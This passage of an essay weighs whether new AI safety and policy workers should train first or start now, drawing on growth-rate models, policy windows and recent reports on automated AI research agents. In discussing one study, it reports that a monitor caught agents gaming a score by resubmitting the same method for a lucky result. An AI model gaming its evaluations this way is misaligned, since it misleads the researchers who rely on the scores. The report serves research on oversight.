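When both rates are small, the expression in the outer brackets is about 1 + g + h. As a rule of thumb, delay is worthwhile only if her yearly productivity growth exceeds the field's growth rate plus the yearly chance of being too late.

With McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical safety and, for illustration, a 10% yearly chance that the work comes too late, each year of delay must raise her output by about 34% to break even, and two years of study must raise it by about 81%. The same threshold applies if study delays a long career and makes every later year more productive, because every year of that career comes two years later.

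Put another way, one person who starts now is worth 1.81 equally able people who start in two years. Leaders of effective altruist organisations gave similar answers in 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), where half said they would give up two suitable hires in two years' time to keep their most recent hire. But the survey is old, and someone the employer has already trained is a poor stand-in for a newcomer.

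80,000 Hours uses a gentler rule in its 2026 chapter: even someone who cares only about the next five years would, roughly speaking, get more done by spending one of them becoming 30% more productive for the other four, since 4 × 1.3 = 5.2. This assumes that all five years are equally valuable. If each year is worth less than the last at the rates above, the four later years together are worth only about twice as much as the first, and the year of study has to raise output by about 50% to break even.

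Ordinary improvement with age is much too slow to meet these thresholds. In the American data that 80,000 Hours cites, average earnings more than double between the ages of 25 and 55. They grow by about 6.5% a year up to the age of 24 and 3.3% a year from 25 to 34. College graduates earn around 50% more than people who stop after high school. *Should young EAs really focus on career capital* objects that pay may rise with age partly because of hierarchy and custom. If so, productivity grows even more slowly than these figures suggest, and some of the growth in pay comes from reaching senior posts, which a whole generation cannot do at once.

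Study easily meets the threshold when it enables someone to do a job they couldn't do before. Daniel Ziegler could program when he left college but could not yet do machine learning research. He asked an OpenAI researcher how to enter the field, studied with a housemate for six weeks and then joined OpenAI's safety team. On the rule's assumptions, six weeks of study has to raise output by only about 3.5% to make up for the delay. Rashida Polk, who had been a nurse for eight years, joined the Horizon Fellowship and within two years was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19. 80,000 Hours selected both cases as success stories, so they show that a fast route exists but not how often it works.

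A six-year doctorate that was pure preparation would have to raise a person's output much more, to nearly six times its starting level. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours advised that whether to do a machine learning doctorate hardly depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. Its 2025 policy guide says that doctorates are generally not worth the time for policy careers, except for research-heavy roles and some posts where agencies value them. Both pieces of advice can be right, because a doctoral student who works on AI safety from her first year is already doing research, so the rule counts only part of her six years as delay.

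### Which growth rate to use

The 81% threshold applies when the value of each year's work depends on how many people are working that year. For alignment research, the chapter from 2026 suggests that the total amount of work done before AI reaches human level matters most. If so, a year's work adds to the same total whether she does it in 2026 or 2028, regardless of how many colleagues she has at the time. The threshold then no longer depends on the growth rate, and two years of study has to raise her output by only 23% to pay off.

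Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. According to the same chapter, people who spread ideas or build a movement get compounding returns, because those they persuade go on to persuade others. Some research also has to happen in sequence. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before they start the next. If a safety method needs five steps, adding researchers in the last year will not make up for starting late.

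Ord also gave a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong problem or do what others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and he favoured education, influence and other resources that people could redirect. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. By late 2026, researchers could test ideas on systems far closer to the ones that worried him, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014.

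A defender of long preparation can also reply that newcomers do not all compete with one another. When many juniors join a field, experienced people become more valuable because each has more juniors to supervise.

This changes the growth rate in the rule. Suppose that a field's effective effort is the square root of the number of seniors times the square root of the number of juniors, as in the earlier example of money and talent. With logarithmic returns, the value of adding one senior depends only on how many seniors there already are. If senior staff grow by 5% a year while the whole field grows by 21%, the relevant growth rate for someone preparing for a senior role is 5%. The table shows how much study must increase a person's output to be worthwhile under each assumption, given a 10% yearly chance of being too late.

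| Growth rate that applies | One year | Two years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because only the final total counts | 11% | 23% | 88% |
| 5% (seniors, for illustration) | 17% | 36% | 152% |
| 21% (McAleese's estimate for technical safety) | 34% | 81% | 490% |
| 30% (his estimate for non-technical work) | 44% | 109% | 808% |

The reply holds only for a while, because some of today's juniors will become seniors. If 2,000 people finish fellowships in 2026 and a tenth of them can supervise others by 2031, 200 more seniors will be competing for the same role. Our graduate would benefit most from the shortage if she became senior before they did. Two years of study would not make her an experienced supervisor, and she would probably get there faster by working beside one.

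Over a full career, the rule also overstates how much a person loses by waiting. Technical safety cannot grow by 21% a year for 40 years, because the field would then go from 604 people to more than a million. On the rule's assumptions, the first five years account for about three quarters of the value of a long career with constant output. The reference entry *Career capital* instead treats the value of career capital as roughly proportional to the years a person has left to use it. For a 22-year-old, the truth probably lies between these views, and closer to the entry's if growth soon slows.

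### A reserve for policy windows

In policy, the value of a year's work can change much more than any steady growth rate allows, because an event can open a policy window, a period in which officials are suddenly willing to act. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about meatpacking. When COVID-19 arrived, long-standing specialists in biological threats became trusted advisers almost immediately. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should build expertise and connections before a subject becomes urgent, because those who switch to it afterwards may be too late.

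Flynn gave similar advice in 2017, which amounts to keeping a reserve of people who know the subject and the institutions, most of whom do little AI policy work in an ordinary year. The delay rule does not suit them well. If nearly all the good comes in a few decisive months, spending a year learning how Congress works sacrifices little impact before those months but a great deal during them.

A reserve of qualified people can also be useful after ordinary jobs have filled up. In the first model, about 30 of the 300 entrants are qualified for 20 posts. If one year in five brings a window in which Congress and the agencies can use 60 such people, every qualified person is useful that year, and one more entrant adds 0.10 filled posts. Averaged over all years, she adds about 0.021, roughly twelve times what she adds without windows. If windows came one year in twenty, the average would be about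 0.007.

The main unknowns are therefore how often policy windows open and how many people they can absorb, and history does not settle either. The examples are all cases where Congress acted, so they leave out crises that passed without any law. They show that laws can pass quickly, but not that trained specialists made those laws better. Congress did not restrict cigarette advertising, however, until nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer, which would have given a latecomer plenty of time to train.

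Acting fast can also produce the wrong law. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid crisis. Congress passed major legislation in 2016 and 2018, but it dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving up deaths, which kept rising through 2022. This is evidence that expertise is needed when a policy window opens, though experts would have to understand how the threat was changing as well as how bills pass.

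Reserves also deteriorate as contacts leave office, technical knowledge quickly goes out of date and people lose interest. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who takes a detour to stay involved in small ways, such as attending conferences or volunteering, so that they don't drift from their original aim. Members of the reserve may also be in the wrong agency when they are needed, since nobody can be sure which part of government will take charge. In its older article, 80,000 Hours suggests one remedy, which is to become someone officials consult wherever they decide to make AI policy.

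In an interview with Qureshi (2026), 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd argued that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date for advanced AI, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. The official's contacts and authority are useful now and may be gone after the next election, while the graduate has little to lose by spending a year learning. Todd also thought people could move into policy roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. If that is true of many roles, the case for preparing a large reserve of people in advance is weaker, because some of the people needed during a policy window could join after it opened. It seems least likely to be true of jobs that depend on trust or a security clearance.

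A field can prepare for several AI timelines at once, which is hard for one person to do. Ord returned to the timing of careers in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, where he argued that nobody can pin down when AI will transform the world. He thought this uncertainty mattered even more for the collective mix of work than for any one person's plans. In a later interview with Wiblin, he called for a balanced portfolio but agreed that work aimed at early arrival was more concrete and more neglected. So the field should have some people building career capital for later, but if too many of those entering now are doing so, the next one would add more by starting work.

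Our graduate can do some of both if she chooses a job where preparation is itself useful. In a year at a congressional office, she would learn how bills pass and could advise on AI whenever the subject came up. If no window opened, her work would still have helped the office. A two-year degree that she wanted mainly for its prestige would leave her with much less if no window opened, and if one opened in the first year, she would still be studying.

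## What automated research and short timelines do to the value of another person

The headcounts so far leave out AI systems. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for each workday of human labour, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. If agents do the same work as people, they crowd technical safety as extra staff would, so our graduate adds less by joining. But if they need people to direct them, she might get far more done than a newcomer could have a few years ago.

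### What stays scarce

Suppose 100 people do safety research. Each project takes 2 weeks of judgement (choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer) and 18 weeks of execution, so each person finishes 2.5 projects in a 50-week year. Agents then take over the execution. The table shows what one more person adds, depending on what now limits the field. Her value is 100 times her projects divided by everyone's projects, assuming logarithmic returns and a k of 100.

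| What limits the field | Projects a year | Projects she adds | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour, before agents | 250 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Judgement | 2,500 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Computing power, enough for 1,000 projects | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to agents, which only 40 people have | 1,150 | 25 with access, 2.5 without | 2.2 or 0.2 |
| Trust: companies and officials act only on results checked by 20 people, who can each check 30 a year | 600 | 30 if they trust her, otherwise 0 | 5.0 or 0 |
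| Total labour: agents do whole projects, as many as 900 people would | 2,500 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The field finishes 2,500 projects whether judgement is scarce or agents do everything, but another person adds ten times as much value when judgement is scarce. Even then, she adds no more than she would have before agents arrived, because her colleagues have also become ten times as productive. If returns followed a square-root curve, she would add about three times as much as before.

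Faster agents wouldn't raise the number of projects per person above 25, since each project still needs two weeks of human judgement. Engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports, for example, that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, and that human review became a new bottleneck.

Computing power and access already look scarce outside the largest companies. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. That comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, which a small nonprofit might have to pay on top of a salary. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic strictly limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and its later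 Fable 5 model gives degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. A safety researcher who trains models outside the company may therefore get worse help than one inside it.

### Problems with a score to improve

Agents do best where someone has already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults of language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. Each already had public tests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, retrained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one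 test per fault from the agents, and for all ten faults the leading method also improved the score on the hidden test.

For comparison, 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Five agents could run for 48 hours for about $960, excluding training hardware, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

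The contest was uneven because the humans never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts per fault. The best of 150 noisy scores will also look better than it is. Chen and colleagues ran another experiment that bears more directly on the value of another person, comparing 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so one more researcher's suggestion made no measurable difference. This doesn't mean human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the existing human research.

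People still chose the faults, built the tests and set the rules. They also needed to watch for cheating, which a monitor found in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Agents working this way have no score to improve when a fault has no test. A person could give thousands of agents useful work by turning a newly noticed fault into a reliable test, but would have to compete with them to find another remedy for a well-measured fault.

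### Problems without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the same model on questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles its training data. Agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and more money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both of which mean rejection.

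The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same problems.

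Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders also had their own preferred answers to the questions, which they had spent months on, while the AI had six days. Nobody gave a new research fellow the same task and the same amount of time, which would have been the most useful comparison for our graduate. But the AI's poor judgement on open questions suggests that agents still need direction there, and that a person who can provide it adds more than one who can only run the experiments.

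### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

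Anthropic published its own figures the same month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

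The companies that sell the agents reported all these figures themselves and chose what to measure, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its numbers. The figures also cover AI development as a whole. In one sample week in July, safety work received only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, so a company-wide average may be a poor guide to its safety teams.

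Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence still. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure was lower. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. Faster staff also don't speed up progress in proportion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

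Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed AI models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. A good researcher's judgement was therefore still useful in April, but anyone planning to rely on it for a whole career should expect the models to keep improving.

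### Fewer openings for people who only carry out experiments

The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years. They expected more demand for people with research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are promising, and for people who can direct AI systems and tell whether the results are sound. Most technical employers still preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda, but a majority expected people who can start a new line of research to become more valuable within two years. Nobody has systematically checked the accuracy of the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report, so these newer ones should carry limited weight. But Zurek reached the same conclusion about juniors in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, partly on MATS's evidence, and some people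 at AI companies are more definite. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

Agents could make the shortage of supervisors worse for juniors, because agents need supervision too. If a senior researcher gets more done in an hour of supervising agents than in an hour of supervising a new employee, the employer may stop hiring juniors even when it has the money. MATS's interviewees found that experienced engineers used coding agents much better than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite.

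Agents can also provide some of the help that juniors need. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at finding what had gone wrong, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. If the same happens in safety organisations, a senior researcher might be able to supervise three juniors instead of two.

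In ten years the field will still need people with good judgement, most of whom would normally have started by running other people's experiments. An employer that replaces its juniors with agents saves money now but trains nobody to take over from its senior staff. Anthropic has raised the same concern about its own engineers' technical expertise and mentorship. Donors, who already fund fellowships, may have to pay for juniors' first jobs too.

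Preparing for a present shortage can also go wrong. Zurek found that nearly half of the AI company posts on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills, while few programmes taught them. But Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to repairing them. A student who trained only to find flaws would have prepared for the part of the work that AI can now do quickly.

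### Is policy less exposed?

Much of policy work depends on who does it as well as on how well it is done. Voters elect a person, the law gives an official her authority, and a minister wants an adviser whom she can hold responsible. Anthropic expects a great deal from automation, but accepts that more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner or quickly create a long-standing friendship. The citizenship and security clearance rules that exclude some people from government jobs also exclude AI agents.

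A newcomer has little of this protection, because she holds no office and knows few officials. She spends much of her time reading, summarising and drafting, which agents can do quickly. Figures published by Anthropic in 2025 show that people in Washington, DC, used Claude more per head than people in any US state, and that the district's share of use was 3.8 times its share of the population. The figures don't measure how many users worked in policy or whether Claude replaced anyone, but they make it hard to argue that AI hasn't affected the city. When anyone can produce a competent briefing in minutes, officials still have time to read only a few, so another briefing is worth less and being someone whose briefings they read is worth more.

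Technical work can depend on trust too. If a company reports that its agents have made a model safe, a regulator may want a person outside the company to confirm it. Exposure to automation therefore varies within both policy and technical safety, and the most exposed jobs are those in which someone else sets the task and can easily check the result.

A large difference in exposure would still matter. With McAleese's revised counts, one more person adds more in policy unless doubling the technical staff would do 1.21 times as much good as doubling the policy staff. If agents did nine times as much technical work as the 604 people he counted and could fully replace them, while policy stayed the same, that threshold would rise to 12.1. If agents only made each technical researcher ten times as productive, it would stay at 1.21, because under logarithmic returns the extra productivity and the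 extra crowding cancel. So anyone who recommends policy because agents are automating research has to believe that agents replace researchers, and that they replace people much more in research than in policy.

### How soon

Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take, has been doubling roughly every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. If the trend continued, models would manage 96-hour tasks a year later and tasks of about 770 hours, more than four months of full-time work, a year after that. Anthropic says AI could handle tasks worth weeks of human work in 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord thought that AI improving itself probably wouldn't cause explosive growth in capability, and that AGI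 could easily be more than a decade away.

These forecasts don't entirely conflict, because an automated researcher that needs supervision is less than AGI. The trend in task length is also a poor guide to open-ended research, since it comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. Opus 4.8, a later model than the one that managed 12-hour tasks, failed at both questions Kirgis and colleagues set. Anthropic accepts that the trend might flatten if more computing power and data cannot produce good judgement, though it considers this unlikely.

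For our graduate, the date matters most if she is considering long training. Suppose she can start work now or train for two years first, and that agents make her work worthless after a certain date. The delay rule in the previous section spread the risk of being too late evenly over the years. With a fixed date, training has to multiply her yearly output by these amounts to break even:

| Years until agents replace her | Required output after training |
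|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 times |
| 5 | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 1.2 times |
| Equal chance of 3 or 12 | 1.4 times |

When she is unsure which timeline is right, the requirement is much closer to the 12-year figure, because that case contains most of the years she could work. Someone who gives a short timeline a 50% chance therefore shouldn't plan as though it were certain. But a year's work may be worth more if AI arrives early, when fewer other people will be ready. If it were worth three times as much in the three-year case, the requirement would rise to 1.6 times.

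Agents are unlikely to make all her skills worthless at the same time. A two-year course that began in autumn 2026 would finish after OpenAI's target date. If it mainly taught her to implement other people's experiments, employers might no longer need her when she graduated. A similar course that taught her to design reliable tests, or that put her in an agency where officials came to trust her, might be worth more by then.

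### When to do which work

Ord's 2014 paper on the timing of labour also considers three ways of investing in later work: course setting (choosing a good direction), self-improvement (becoming more capable) and growth (bringing in more people). Ord concluded that people concerned with existential risk should put more effort into these over the next decade and do more of the direct work on particular risks afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, so anyone who still cites the paper as a reason to invest first needs a new argument.

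Automation makes some of these investments more valuable and others less so. Spending two years recruiting and training an experimenter adds little if agents can do the same experiments for $4 an hour by then. Choosing a good direction becomes more valuable, because hundreds of agents will pursue whatever target someone sets, even a bad one. Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, argue that automated researchers could be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement would let the researchers' errors pass. The field will have more need for people who have learned to catch such errors as it automates more of its work.

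Some research also can't be sped up by adding agents. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. But they expect that harder faults may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. If so, safety research could fall behind the development of AI capabilities, where feedback arrives sooner. It would then make sense to start the long experiments now and leave the quick searches for later, when agents will be better and cheaper. Policy work has a similar limit, because our graduate can't earn an official's confidence faster by running more agents.
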